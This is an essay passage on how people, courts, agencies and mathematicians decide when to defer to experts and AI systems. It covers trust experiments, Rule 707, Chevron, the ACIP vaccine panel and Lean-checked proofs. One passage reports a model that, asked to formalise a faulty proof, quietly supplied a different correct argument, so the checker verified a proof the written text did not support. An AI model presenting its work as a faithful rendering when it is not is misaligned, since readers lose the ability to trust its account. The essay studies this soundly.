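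The newer experiments give the argument mixed support. In Jones and colleagues' third experiment, 42% of students gave up a correct answer after a conversation with the model, but only 17% did when it just stated its own answer. The model's reasons may explain the difference, but so may flattery, confidence or the chance to answer objections. Marcoccia and colleagues asked their model for brief answers, and people still almost stopped saying "I don't know". So people can defer without seeing reasoning, though seeing it might make them defer more. A direct test would show people the same wrong answers with and without the reasoning and compare how many they accept.

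*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) comes closer to such a test, although it doesn't concern chains of reasoning. Each participant saw an explanation of the AI system's verdict, an explanation of its uncertainty, or no explanation. The groups did not differ in how confident they were in their decisions or in how much they said they relied on the system.

Those participants did respond to the system's certainty. They rated their confidence in their own decisions at about 5.9 out of 7 when the system's certainty was high and 5.6 when it was low. Responding to certainty is useful only if the system is right more often when it is more certain. In Shaw and Nave's experiments, the assistant gave its wrong answers confidently, so a user who relied on its tone would have been misled.

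Hiding the reasoning would also keep users from noticing a false premise in it. In the debate experiments, human judges did best when they could check part of what the debaters claimed. A hospital might reasonably show the reasoning to specialists who can find mistakes in it, and give patients only the verdict and a record of how often such verdicts are right.

### What people say about trusting scientists and AI

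Experiments usually involve a few hundred people from one country, so researchers use surveys to find out how widespread trust is, but survey answers don't always predict behaviour. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked people how they would divide a £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Before deciding, some discussed it with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant, and others with nobody. The study involved 572 people, including the advisers.

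People rated the chatbot as much more trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, but the higher rating didn't change how much they gave. They gave an average of £25.80 after talking to the chatbot, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 after talking to nobody, and these differences could be due to chance. This doesn't show that trust has no effect on what people do, because when the advisers suggested an amount, the averages were similar (£36.70 for the chatbot and £35.90 for the humans). Even someone who completely followed the more trusted adviser would have given about the same.

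In the largest recent survey of trust in scientists, *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries*, Cologna, Mede and colleagues (2025) questioned 71,922 people. They found that most people in most countries trust scientists. They also asked separately how qualified most scientists are (competence), how honest they are (integrity), how concerned they are about people's wellbeing (benevolence) and how much attention they pay to others' views (openness).

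| What people believed about most scientists | Share who agreed |
|---|---|
| They are qualified to do important research | 78% |
| They are honest | 57% |
| They are concerned about people's wellbeing | 56% |
| They pay attention to others' views | 42% |

By Jäger's definition, an epistemic authority must be both able and ready to help. Far more people think scientists are able than think they are ready. Someone who thinks that scientists know their subject but don't listen may reasonably believe them without following their advice, and a single trust score would hide this. People still want scientists to take an active part in policymaking, according to the research team's own summary in Social Science Space, *Survey Says … Most People Trust Scientists* (2025).

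Cologna and colleagues asked about scientists in general, but a person can trust most scientists and still reject what they say about vaccines, or distrust scientists and still take the pills a doctor prescribes. Averages can also miss politically important groups. Cologna and colleagues found no widespread lack of trust, but warned that distrust among even a small minority may affect how governments use scientific evidence.

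Nicole Gillespie, Steven Lockey and colleagues surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries for *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025). Only 46% said they were willing to trust AI systems, but 66% of employees who used AI at work said they had relied on its output without evaluating it. People can evidently rely on a source they wouldn't call trustworthy, perhaps because checking takes time and most of the answers seem good enough. The 46% can't be compared with the figures for scientists, because the survey predates the models of 2026 and "AI systems" could mean anything from a chatbot to a program that screens loan applications.

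Records of what people do outside the laboratory avoid some of these problems. Lack and colleagues cite a 2026 study of Google searches in which fewer than 1% of people clicked on a source linked in the AI summary to check it. This suggests that hardly anyone checks such summaries, but not that everyone believes them. Someone looking up a shop's closing time, for example, may not think the answer is worth checking.

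### From individuals to groups

Nearly all of this research is about individuals, but a group's practice can differ from its members' attitudes. For example, a hospital may have rules against relying on a diagnostic program that all its doctors trust.

A majority vote can also magnify differences in how often individuals give in. In Jones and colleagues' third experiment, 48% of students without feedback abandoned a correct answer after talking with a model that had always been wrong, compared with 21% of those with feedback. Suppose eleven councillors each have a conversation like this with the same model, then vote without discussing it. If each is as likely as a student to give in, and they do so independently, a majority will adopt the wrong answer about 45% of the time without feedback, but only 1.5% of the time with it. Feedback cuts the individual rate by slightly more than half and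 the group's rate by a factor of 30. Real councillors' mistakes would be correlated, so the benefit to the group would probably be smaller.

Groups are also better placed than individuals to arrange feedback. A person who asks a chatbot about her diet or career may never learn whether the advice was good, because too many other things affect the result. A council can check how its advisers' past recommendations turned out before it votes on the next one.

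## How courts and governments grant and withdraw deference to experts

Legislators and judges often write down when they will accept an expert's word. This leaves a record of who received authority, on what terms, and how they later lost it. In the United States, the record is especially full for scientific evidence in court, government agencies' readings of the law, and advice on vaccines.

### Scientific evidence since 1923

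In 1923 a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., heard the case of James Frye, a murder defendant who wanted an expert to tell the jury that he had passed a lie-detector test based on blood pressure. The court kept the evidence out because the method had not gained general acceptance in its field. Under the Frye test, a judge asks whether the relevant scientists think a method works, which is much easier for somebody without scientific training than deciding whether it does.

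The outcome then depends heavily on which scientists the judge considers relevant. If lie detection belongs to physiology, courts may exclude the evidence for decades, but if it is a field of its own, the people who earn a living from lie detector tests will vouch for it. The Frye test also excludes sound new methods until other scientists come to accept them.

The Supreme Court replaced the test for federal courts in 1993, in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*. The families of two children with serious birth defects blamed Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness. The company's expert had reviewed more than 30 studies of over 130,000 patients and found none showing that the drug caused birth defects. The families had eight experts, who relied on animal tests, chemistry and a fresh analysis of the same studies. Lower courts rejected this evidence as not generally accepted, partly because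 nobody had published the new analysis. The Supreme Court held that they had used the wrong test, because the Federal Rules of Evidence, which Congress enacted in 1975, did not mention general acceptance. Judges now had to decide for themselves whether an expert's reasoning was scientifically valid, and the Court suggested what they might consider:

- whether anyone can test the theory or method, and whether anyone has
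- whether other scientists have reviewed it and a journal has published it
- how often it goes wrong, and whether there are standards for using it
- whether the relevant scientists generally accept it

The families still lost. When the case went back to the appeals court, its judges applied the new test and excluded the same experts.

Chief Justice William Rehnquist, who dissented in part, feared that the decision would turn judges into amateur scientists. A survey of 400 state trial judges, published by Sophia Gatowski and colleagues in 2001, gives his worry some support. Only 5% of the judges showed a clear understanding of falsifiability, and only 4% showed a clear understanding of error rates. Levy's objection to laypeople judging between experts seems to apply to most of these judges too.

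Unlike Levy's novice, a judge can hear both sides' experts answer questions under oath, and she can appoint an expert of her own. She decides only whether the method is good enough for the jury to hear about, and the jury decides whether the conclusion is true. In practice, the choice between Daubert and Frye may matter less than lawyers suppose. Edward Cheng and Albert Yoon reasoned in 2005 that if defendants thought federal judges were stricter under Daubert, they would move more cases to federal court from states that kept Frye. They found no sign that a state's test affected how often defendants did this. New York, California and Illinois still use versions of Frye.

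Some federal judges avoided the task Daubert gave them. Rule 702 now requires that an expert's opinion help the jury, rest on sufficient facts or data, come from reliable methods, and reflect a reliable application of those methods to the case. According to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes to the federal rules, many courts had treated these requirements as questions of weight. A judge who thought an expert's data were insufficient would let the jury hear the opinion anyway and decide how much weight to give it. Since a 2023 amendment, the rule has expressly required the side offering an expert to first persuade the judge that the opinion more likely than not meets all the requirements.

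### Evidence from a machine without an expert

Rule 702 covers an AI program if a human expert relies on it in testimony. The committee thinks it is unclear whether the rule also applies to a police officer who testifies that a facial recognition program matched the defendant to a photograph, when she only pressed the button and doesn't know how the program works. In an abstract that appears in Solum (2026), *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem*, the law professor Jeffrey Bellin says that no rule squarely prevents an officer from telling a jury that ChatGPT identified the culprit.

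The committee's proposed remedy, Rule 707, would hold a machine's output to the standards for expert testimony whenever a person who said the same thing would have to meet them. National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that the committee voted 8 to 1 in May 2025 to publish a draft for comment, with the Justice Department voting against. Of the 59 comments submitted on time, three supported the draft as written, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it.

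The Justice Department mainly objects that existing rules are already adequate. In a letter described in Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*, it predicted "profound and non-salutary impacts on litigation". Other critics think the problem hardly exists yet. One witness, whose testimony is in a hearing packet from U.S. Courts (2026), looked for cases in which someone offered a generative AI system's conclusions without an expert and had found none by January 2026. But the American Civil Liberties Union and many others told the committee that AI evidence already reaches courts without an expert, especially in criminal trials. Both claims could be true, because the witness searched only for generative AI, which facial recognition programs generally don't use, and a search of court opinions is likely to miss evidence that nobody challenged.

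A second group of critics feared the rule would cover too much evidence. The American Association for Justice, which represents trial lawyers, warned that location data and surveillance footage, which courts routinely admit, might have to meet the higher standard. The committee responded by narrowing the rule from "machine-generated" evidence to the products of "artificial intelligence". Its definition of AI is still broad, covering any machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people set, including a phone's route planner. Specialists who spoke to the committee in October 2026 also struggled to separate AI-generated conclusions from ordinary uses of software, according to Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026).

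The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) made nearly the opposite complaint, that the draft would encourage people to offer unreliable evidence. Some critics thought that a rule for machine evidence offered without an expert would encourage lawyers not to call experts. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, replied in a letter quoted by Law360 that "the status quo already allows this". She seems right, because a party that offers an AI projection of its losses today usually has to show only that the projection is relevant and authentic, as National Law Review's *Ai Forensic Tools* (2026) explains. The committee nevertheless changed the draft so that the party would ordinarily have to bring an expert to explain the system to the judge. The judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests, only in exceptional circumstances.

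Hiring an expert costs money, and some commentators worry that poorer litigants will suffer. That concern is fair for someone who wants to use an AI tool in a small claim. But a poor defendant identified by a facial recognition program would benefit, because the prosecution would have to prove that the program is reliable. That may require information about training data and error rates that the program's vendor would prefer to keep secret.

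The committee's explanatory note lists checks for judges that overlap with Lange's grounds for withholding deference. Judges should ask whether the training data represent the people involved in the case, whether anyone has tested the system in similar circumstances, whether evaluators independent of the developer have examined it, and whether the other side has learned enough about how it works. If nobody can explain how a system reached its result, judges should usually exclude the result. But the note allows an expert to overcome this by describing how the system learned its task and showing, for example through validation studies, that it rarely makes mistakes. The draft then accepts evidence of reliability in place of the reasons a human expert would have to give.

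The check for similar circumstances matters because a low error rate can mislead. Suppose a facial recognition program wrongly matches one pair of strangers in every 10,000. If police compare a robber's photograph with that of one person they already suspect, a false match is very unlikely. If they search a million driving licence photographs, they can expect about 100 false matches. Even if the program also finds the robber, only about one in 100 matches will be right. A judge could therefore learn little from a study of one-to-one comparisons about how likely a match from a search is to be right.

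Another problem is that nobody can cross-examine an AI system. In *Smith v. Arizona* (2024), the Supreme Court held that prosecutors violate a defendant's rights if one forensic expert explains a drug test by passing on an absent analyst's findings, because the defendant can't cross-examine the analyst. The committee suggests that judges warn jurors not to assume that a machine is right. A warning alone may not help much. Shaw and Nave's participants followed an assistant's wrong answers about four times in five, although they had nobody arguing the other side.

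Bellin would use the hearsay rule instead. Witnesses generally can't repeat what another person told them outside court, and he would extend this to what an AI system told them, with exceptions for the kinds of statement that courts should admit. The committee thinks the hearsay rule probably doesn't apply to AI, because the remedy for hearsay is cross-examination, which is impossible with a machine. That explains why the rule doesn't cover machines now, but it is a weak reason not to extend it, since being unable to cross-examine a machine is a reason to be cautious about its evidence. The exceptions are a harder problem for Bellin. Lawmakers wrote the existing ones for people. One, for example, assumes that someone who believes she is dying has little reason to lie. It isn't obvious which circumstances make a program's output more trustworthy.

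Rule 707 remains a draft. In May 2026 the committee decided to study its revised version further instead of publishing it for another round of comments. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated at the time that no version could take effect for more than three years. On 3 November, *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (Overley, 2026) reported that officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project.

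### Whose reading of a law counts

Judges must also decide how far to trust government agencies' interpretations of the laws those agencies administer. For forty years the leading case was *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1984). Congress had required companies to get a permit before building or altering a large "stationary source" of air pollution in areas with dirty air. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) decided to treat a whole factory as one source, so a company could add a polluting boiler without a permit if it cut pollution elsewhere on the site. Environmental groups said the boiler was itself a source.

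The Supreme Court sided with the agency and set out a two-step test. A court first asks whether Congress has directly answered the question. If it has, that answer is final. If the law is silent or ambiguous, the court asks only whether the agency's reading is permissible, even if the judges would have read the law differently.

The second step worked as a form of preemption, because a judge who thought another reading was better had to set her opinion aside. The Court justified this partly by the agency's technical knowledge and partly by its accountability to an elected president, which judges lack. The agency therefore counted both as an authority on the subject and as a body in authority.

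The combination caused trouble when agencies changed their minds. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) can regulate "telecommunications services" more tightly than "information services". In 2005 the Supreme Court deferred to the FCC's view that cable broadband was an information service. In 2016 an appeals court deferred to the opposite view about broadband, and in 2019 the same court deferred again when the FCC, under a new president, changed back. Judges could hardly have learned what the words meant from an agency that contradicted itself. But if they thought Congress had left a policy choice to the agency, it made sense to accept whichever choice the current government made.

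The Court overruled Chevron in June 2024, in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Herring fishermen had objected to a rule that could make them pay up to $710 a day for government-approved observers on their boats. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 requires courts to decide all relevant questions of law, and that agencies have no special skill in resolving ambiguities in statutes. Justice Elena Kagan replied that resolving many ambiguities requires knowledge of the subject, such as how long a chain of amino acids must be to count as a "protein" under a law about medicines. She has a point about proteins, since a judge can't settle that question with a dictionary and grammar. Roberts's argument is stronger for questions like whether a law that allows observers also allows the government to make fishermen pay for them.

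Judges may still learn from agencies. The Court pointed them to *Skidmore v. Swift* (1944), a case about overtime pay for meat-packing workers who spent nights on call in case of fire. It held that an agency's opinion deserves weight according to how thoroughly the agency considered the question, how sound its reasoning is, how consistent it has been, and anything else that makes the opinion persuasive. This is close to the total evidence view, because judges weigh the agency's opinion along with everything else. The test is also practical for outsiders, since a judge who knows nothing about broadband can see that the FCC has changed its position three times.

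The change has made the most difference where an agency's case depended on the meaning of a word. In January 2025 another federal appeals court rejected the FCC's latest attempt to classify broadband as a telecommunications service. The court decided the question itself, so a future FCC can't simply restore the classification and expect a court to accept it. In June 2025 the Supreme Court held that trial judges in private lawsuits over junk faxes did not have to accept the FCC's reading of the law either.

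But courts still defer to agencies on many other questions. In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), opponents of an 88-mile railway in Utah argued that officials should have studied the effects of the oil drilling and refining it would encourage. The Supreme Court told judges to give agencies substantial deference on how far such a study must go. In *Urias-Orellana v. Bondi* (2026), it told appeals courts to defer to the immigration authorities on whether the harm an asylum seeker suffered amounts to persecution, even when the facts are undisputed.

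The line between these cases is hard to draw, because someone could describe the asylum case as a dispute about the meaning of "persecution", or the railway case as one about the meaning of "environmental effects". Congress can avoid the problem by expressly giving an agency the power to define a term, and judges must then respect the agency's choice within the limits Congress set.

### The federal vaccine committee and its rivals

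The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP) is a group of outside experts who advise the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) on who should receive which vaccines. The CDC's director can reject its advice, but lawmakers have made many decisions depend on it. Under a 1993 law, the committee's votes determine which vaccines the government buys for about half of American children. Under the Affordable Care Act of 2010, most private insurers must pay for vaccines that the committee recommends and the CDC adopts. Many states also used its recommendations to decide which vaccines children needed before starting school or which ones a pharmacist could give.

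In June 2025 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a longtime critic of vaccines, dismissed all 17 members of the federal vaccine advisory committee. He said this was necessary to restore public confidence, because conflicts of interest had turned the committee into a rubber stamp that had never recommended against a vaccine. He also complained that the new administration could not otherwise appoint a majority until 2028.

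Only the first of these reasons concerns independence, and the evidence for it was weak by 2025. A study published that August by Genevieve Kanter and colleagues found that the share of members reporting a conflict of interest had fallen from about 43% in 2000 to 5% in 2024. The committee had also advised against the nasal spray flu vaccine in 2016. Kennedy's complaint about the majority was a reason to want control of the committee whether or not its advice was sound.

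The new members voted to weaken the recommendations for hepatitis B vaccination of newborns and for COVID-19 vaccination. On 5 January 2026 the CDC went further and cut the number of vaccines it recommended for all children.

People who had followed the committee now had to decide whether they had trusted the committee itself or its former members. A state law that names ACIP applies to whoever sits on it, so a state with such a law would follow Kennedy's appointees unless it changed the law. In September 2025, California changed its law to keep the federal recommendations as they had stood on 1 January 2025 and let its own health department update them, with guidance from professional bodies such as the American Academy of Pediatrics. California also joined Oregon, Washington and Hawaii in issuing joint recommendations. The main association of health insurers promised that, until the end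 of 2026, its members would continue to cover every vaccine that was recommended on 1 September 2025.

The Academy, which represents 67,000 paediatricians, had agreed with the CDC on a common schedule since 1995. It began to depart from the government's advice in August 2025, when it recommended COVID-19 vaccination for all children aged six to 23 months. In January 2026 it published a complete schedule that kept the vaccines the CDC had dropped from its universal list. Critics question the Academy's independence too. The Defender's *Lawyers for RFK Jr. Ask Court to Allow CDC Vaccine Advisers* points out that the Academy takes money from Pfizer, Moderna, Merck and Sanofi. The Defender has its own interest in the dispute, because it belongs to Children's Health Defense, a group that Kennedy used to chair and that is suing the Academy. Still, a state that left ACIP because it doubted the committee's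 independence should also examine the Academy's.

The Academy and other medical groups had sued Kennedy in July 2025. On 16 March 2026 a federal judge, Brian Murphy, ruled largely in their favour. Cyprus Mail's *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments* (2026) reports that he concluded Kennedy had ignored the legal requirement for federal advisory committees to be balanced and had chosen "distinctly unqualified" people. Murphy blocked 13 appointments, the votes the new committee had taken, and the January cut to the childhood schedule. The government appealed only against the block on the appointments, and the rest of the order stayed in place.

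The appeals court heard the case on 6 October 2026, and its judges seemed to doubt Murphy's legal reasoning. Chief Judge David Barron said that the order did not explain why blocking the appointees was authorised or justified. *The ACIP Case Gets Stranger*, by Malone and Malone, gives the fullest account of the judges' questions, but it is hardly neutral, since Robert Malone was one of Kennedy's appointees to the committee in 2025. According to the Malones, Barron noted that the law lets a court "postpone" an agency's action, but these appointments had already taken effect. Judge William Kayatta asked whether the Academy would be injured if the new committee met and recommended exactly what the Academy wanted. The Academy's lawyer said yes, because the committee would still be unbalanced.

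The Malones take this answer as proof that the lawsuit goes too far. They may be right as a matter of law, because American courts hear only plaintiffs who have suffered a real injury. But the answer makes sense for anyone who has to rely on the committee without checking its work. Miller's conditions suggest that agreement among a balanced group is better evidence than agreement among people chosen for their views, even if both groups recommend the same thing today.

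Precedents also support the government. *ACIP Goes Back to Court* (Malone and Malone) notes that the head of the EPA dismissed the members of two scientific committees in 2021 and that a district court rejected a claim that the new committees were unbalanced. That case shows that a new government may replace all of a committee's members, but not that it may appoint anyone it likes.

The court did not rule on the day of the hearing. The committee had not met since December 2025, and the government said the committee had too few members to make recommendations on flu shots and other vaccines. Each side blamed the other. The government's lawyer said that any new committee would end up in court again. Law360's *Med Groups Slam HHS 'Red Herring' Bid To Fast-Track Appeal* reports that the medical groups had blamed the health department in June for months of delay. A group of states has brought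 a similar lawsuit.

### Four forms of revocation

The mildest way to withdraw trust is to overrule one verdict. In September 2021 ACIP voted 9 to 6 against COVID-19 boosters for people whose jobs exposed them to the virus. The CDC's director, Rochelle Walensky, thought this was a mistake and recommended the boosters anyway, while accepting the committee's other advice. The law gave her the final decision, and the committee carried on as before. A judge who excludes one expert's opinion under Rule 702 does much the same, though the side that called the expert may lose its case as a result. Overruling works only if somebody in the delegating group can recognise a bad verdict, which a council that knows no hydrology can rarely do.

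A group can instead narrow the topic on which it defers. In 2023 Maryland's highest court considered firearms examiners, who compare marks on bullets to tell which gun fired them. It found that studies of their accuracy did not support the confidence with which they testified. Because of the risk of error, an examiner could still say that the marks on a bullet were consistent with a particular gun, but not that the bullet had come from it. In *King v. Burwell* (2015), years before it overruled Chevron, the Supreme Court refused to defer to the tax authorities about health insurance subsidies. It doubted that Congress had meant to give them this authority, partly because they had no expertise in health insurance. In both cases judges had the power to act on their own. Narrowing lets a group keep relying on what the expert does well, but somebody must then enforce the limit, and people will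 argue about which questions fall within it, as they now argue about what counts as law or fact after Loper Bright.

Moving authority to another group has more drawbacks. California turned to its own health department and the professional bodies because it doubted the independence of the federal committee, ACIP, under its new members. Only the state legislature could rewrite the state laws that named ACIP, and no state could change what federal law requires of insurers. People who move between states may now get conflicting advice, and parents who see official bodies disagree may trust none of them. Kennedy also moved authority to other people, but he replaced the committee's members and kept its name, which required no new law and gave most of the people who relied on the committee no say.

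Users of AI systems face a similar problem. If a hospital requires doctors to follow a company's diagnostic program, and the company replaces the program's model, the doctors will be following a different source under the old name. The hospital could approve only the version it has tested, much as California fixed a date for the federal recommendations. It would then need a way to approve later versions, or its doctors would miss the improvements.

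The last form is to end deference altogether, as the Supreme Court did in Loper Bright for the meaning of statutes. The Court reasoned that courts had never had the right to hand this job to agencies, so it did not need to show that agencies had read the laws badly. Only the Supreme Court, or Congress by passing a law, could have done this. Lower courts had to keep applying Chevron until the Supreme Court overruled it, although the Court itself had not relied on the case for years. Judges now have to settle many technical questions that they used to leave to agencies. To limit the disruption, the Court said that earlier decisions made under Chevron would stand.

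A group that stops deferring to experts because of their errors can't easily leave their past verdicts alone. From the early 1980s, the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) compared the chemical make-up of bullets from crime scenes and bullets belonging to suspects, and its examiners sometimes told juries that both had come from the same box. In 2004 a committee of the National Research Council found that the chemical analysis was sound but didn't support such conclusions, because manufacturers make huge numbers of bullets from the same batch of lead. The FBI stopped using the method the next year, after about 2,500 cases. Every conviction that had depended on it was open to doubt, and in 2007 the FBI agreed to look for cases in which its examiners had overstated the evidence.

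Doubts about experts' independence sometimes extend to their past decisions. If a committee's members had hidden payments from a vaccine company, people would have to review the votes that affected that company, but probably not all the others. Murphy's order went further by blocking the new committee's votes as well as its appointments. He could do that because there were only a few months of votes. Doing the same for a program that had advised thousands of doctors or police officers every day for years would be much harder, because people would need to know which version had given each answer and what information it had received. Under the note to Rule 707, judges should ask what records a system keeps, what it deletes, and whether anyone can reproduce its output. A group should ask the same questions before it starts to rely on a system, since it can't recover records that nobody kept.

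## How mathematics, weather forecasting and medicine came to accept machine results

How much evidence a group should want before relying on a machine depends partly on how soon it would learn of a mistake. A computer can check a proof within hours if someone has written it in the right form. A weather forecast proves right or wrong within days, but a cancer that a screening program misses may stay hidden for two years. Mathematicians, forecasters and doctors all now use machine results that nobody can fully follow, but they asked for different evidence first.

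### Proofs too long for people to check

According to the four-colour theorem, four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring countries share a colour. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it at the University of Illinois in 1976. They drew up a list of arrangements of countries, almost 1,500 in the published version, and showed that every map must contain at least one of them. They then used a computer to show that none of these arrangements could appear in the smallest map that needed five colours, so no such map exists. The computation took more than 1,000 hours, and nobody could repeat it by hand.

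In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko compared mathematicians' acceptance of the computer's work to a story about Martians. A brilliant Martian mathematician called Simon proves many theorems that others can follow, then starts announcing results whose proofs are too long for anyone else to check. The other Martians accept them because Simon says so. Tymoczko thought the human mathematicians were also appealing to an authority, though they might have better evidence that theirs was reliable.

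Mathematicians became more confident mainly by redoing the work. Neil Robertson, Daniel Sanders, Paul Seymour and Robin Thomas first tried to check Appel and Haken's proof but gave up, partly because of its long sections worked out by hand. In 1997 they published a simpler proof with 633 arrangements, which other people could check with their own programs. In 2005 Georges Gonthier, a computer scientist at Microsoft Research, announced that he had checked a complete proof, including the computer's part, with a program called a proof assistant.

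In 1998 Thomas Hales submitted a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which holds that no way of packing equal balls fills more than about 74% of space. The proof had about 250 pages of text and three gigabytes of programs and data. The *Annals of Mathematics* appointed twelve referees. After four years they were 99% certain that the proof was correct, but they could not certify all the computer calculations and had run out of energy. The journal published the text in 2005 anyway.

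Mathematicians want more than the 99% chance of being right that would satisfy most councils, because they build long arguments out of earlier results. If a proof depends on 50 theorems, each with an independent 99% chance of being correct, the chance that all 50 are correct is only about 60%.

Hales decided to remove the doubt by having proof assistants check everything. He estimated that this would take one person about 20 years. He and 21 colleagues finished in 2014, more than a decade after he started.

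### What Lean checks

A proof assistant checks a proof written in a formal language, in which every definition and step is explicit. Lean, a proof assistant that many mathematicians now use, relies on a small core program called the kernel. The kernel accepts a step only if it follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, whether a person or an AI system wrote it. Mathematicians can therefore accept an AI system's proof without deciding whether the system is an authority. They must trust the kernel instead, but it is short enough for specialists to read, and they can run the same proof through other checking programs.

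Until recently, hardly anyone had the time to write formal proofs. In *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, Cook (2026) recalls how tedious the work was and quotes a 2005 estimate by Henk Barendregt and Freek Wiedijk that formalising a single page of an undergraduate textbook took about a week. At that rate, a 166-page proof would take more than three years, even if research were as easy to formalise as a textbook.

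Lean doesn't check whether a formal statement means what its author intended. For example, Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, so subtracting 5 from 3 gives 0. Someone who wrote a firm's income and costs as natural numbers could prove in Lean that no firm ever makes a loss. A proof is also worthless if its assumptions contradict one another, because any conclusion then follows. People therefore have to read the statement and every definition it depends on. They must also check that the author hasn't added new axioms or used "sorry", a keyword that makes Lean accept a gap in the proof.

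This is much less work than reading the whole proof, but it takes someone who knows the subject. A group that relies on a formal proof still relies on people, but to answer a smaller question.

### The Navier–Stokes proof

For about 90 years mathematicians had wondered whether the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, allow a smoothly moving fluid to develop a singularity, a point where its speed grows without limit in a finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for an answer. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), about 10,000 AI agents running on an unreleased model worked on the problem for 88 hours and found that a singularity can form. Another model, GPT-6 Astra, then wrote and checked a version of the proof in Lean in 17 hours.

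The proof concerns a fluid that starts at rest and moves because an outside force acts on it. Two of the four official versions of the problem allow such a force, so the proof counts as an answer, but it doesn't settle whether a singularity can form when no force acts.

The requirement that the force be smooth shows why somebody has to read the formal statement. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had already found singularities with forces too irregular for the prize (Quanta Magazine, *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, 2026). If the Lean definition of a smooth force had been too loose, Lean might have accepted a theorem much like theirs.

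Mathematicians soon came to believe the result, but they could learn very little from the 166-page paper. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) quotes Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University, who said two weeks after the announcement that there seemed to be a consensus that the proof was correct, because the Lean code had compiled as expected. He also said the paper doesn't explain which parts are important and which are routine, and James Maynard of Oxford found it hard to extract any human understanding from it.

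These reactions are consistent, because the mathematicians wanted a verdict but also hoped to learn why the equations break down. The ideas might help with turbulence or with other equations. Maynard and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, signed a statement complaining that AI companies and mathematicians have "misaligned goals".

The Clay Institute has been slower to accept the proof. Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI* reports that the institute described the problem as "apparently" solved. Under the institute's rules, which TVP World's *OpenAI claims AI solved a Millennium Prize math problem* summarises, a solution must appear in an approved publication, survive at least two years of scrutiny and win broad acceptance before the institute considers a prize. OpenAI has said it won't claim the prize.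 Although a computer checked the proof in a day, people still need to read the paper itself.

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, found that parts of the paper don't match the Lean code. One lemma in the paper bounds a solution's first *m* derivatives, given bounds on the first *m* + 4 derivatives of the function the solution comes from. The closest Lean version needs bounds on the first *m* + 5, so it proves less. Elsewhere, the Lean code proves a different bound from the paper's, using a different method.

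Bastounis and colleagues use a simpler example to explain how this can happen. Suppose someone wants to prove that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. This is true because the expression equals (x − 1)²(x + 1). But the person writes (x − 1)(x + 1)² by mistake, which gives −1 instead of 1 when x is 0. When they gave GPT-6 Astra this faulty proof and asked for a Lean version, the model used the correct factorization and returned a valid proof. Lean therefore verified the theorem, but the written proof was still wrong.

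An AI system that formalises a proof keeps revising its version until Lean accepts it. Lean checks only whether the formal proof establishes the formal statement, not whether it follows the original proof. If the original proof is wrong, the system can succeed only by finding another argument.

Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that OpenAI's written proof is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the Lean code solves the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs. The mismatch between the written proof and the code therefore hardly matters to someone who needs only the theorem, but it does matter to a mathematician who wants to use the lemma about *m* + 4 derivatives in another proof, because Lean hasn't checked that lemma as the paper states it.

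Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no computer program can faithfully translate every possible mathematical text, because resolving ambiguities is harder than some problems that mathematicians have proved no program can solve. This result concerns translation in general, so people can still compare one paper with one piece of code, as Bastounis and colleagues did with help from GPT-6 Astra. Authors could make such comparisons easier. *Unit* (2026), which describes a new proof checker, recommends writing formal proofs whose named parts correspond to the steps of a detailed written proof, but acknowledges that this can't guarantee a match.

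### 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 more manuscripts by an internal model, covering 372 groups of results. Most of the results came from a single agent answering a single prompt, according to Dent's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026). OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* said that the company was including Lean versions of many of the proofs and would add others as it obtained them. In October, Tom's Hardware's *AI causes uproar in mathematics as experts warn against sharing research* put the number with Lean versions at about 300. By late November about 42% of the main results had one, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), which drew on OpenAI's own repository. If both figures count manuscripts, the share hardly changed, since 300 of 722 is also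 about 42%.

Mathematicians need to check that the statements of the formalised results match OpenAI's claims, and then decide whether the results are interesting. For the other results, they have little more evidence than they would for any unreviewed paper.

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. The company also revised 14 others to fix proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. OpenAI credits an internal audit with finding the errors, according to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, while Infobae, citing *Scientific American*, credits outside experts.

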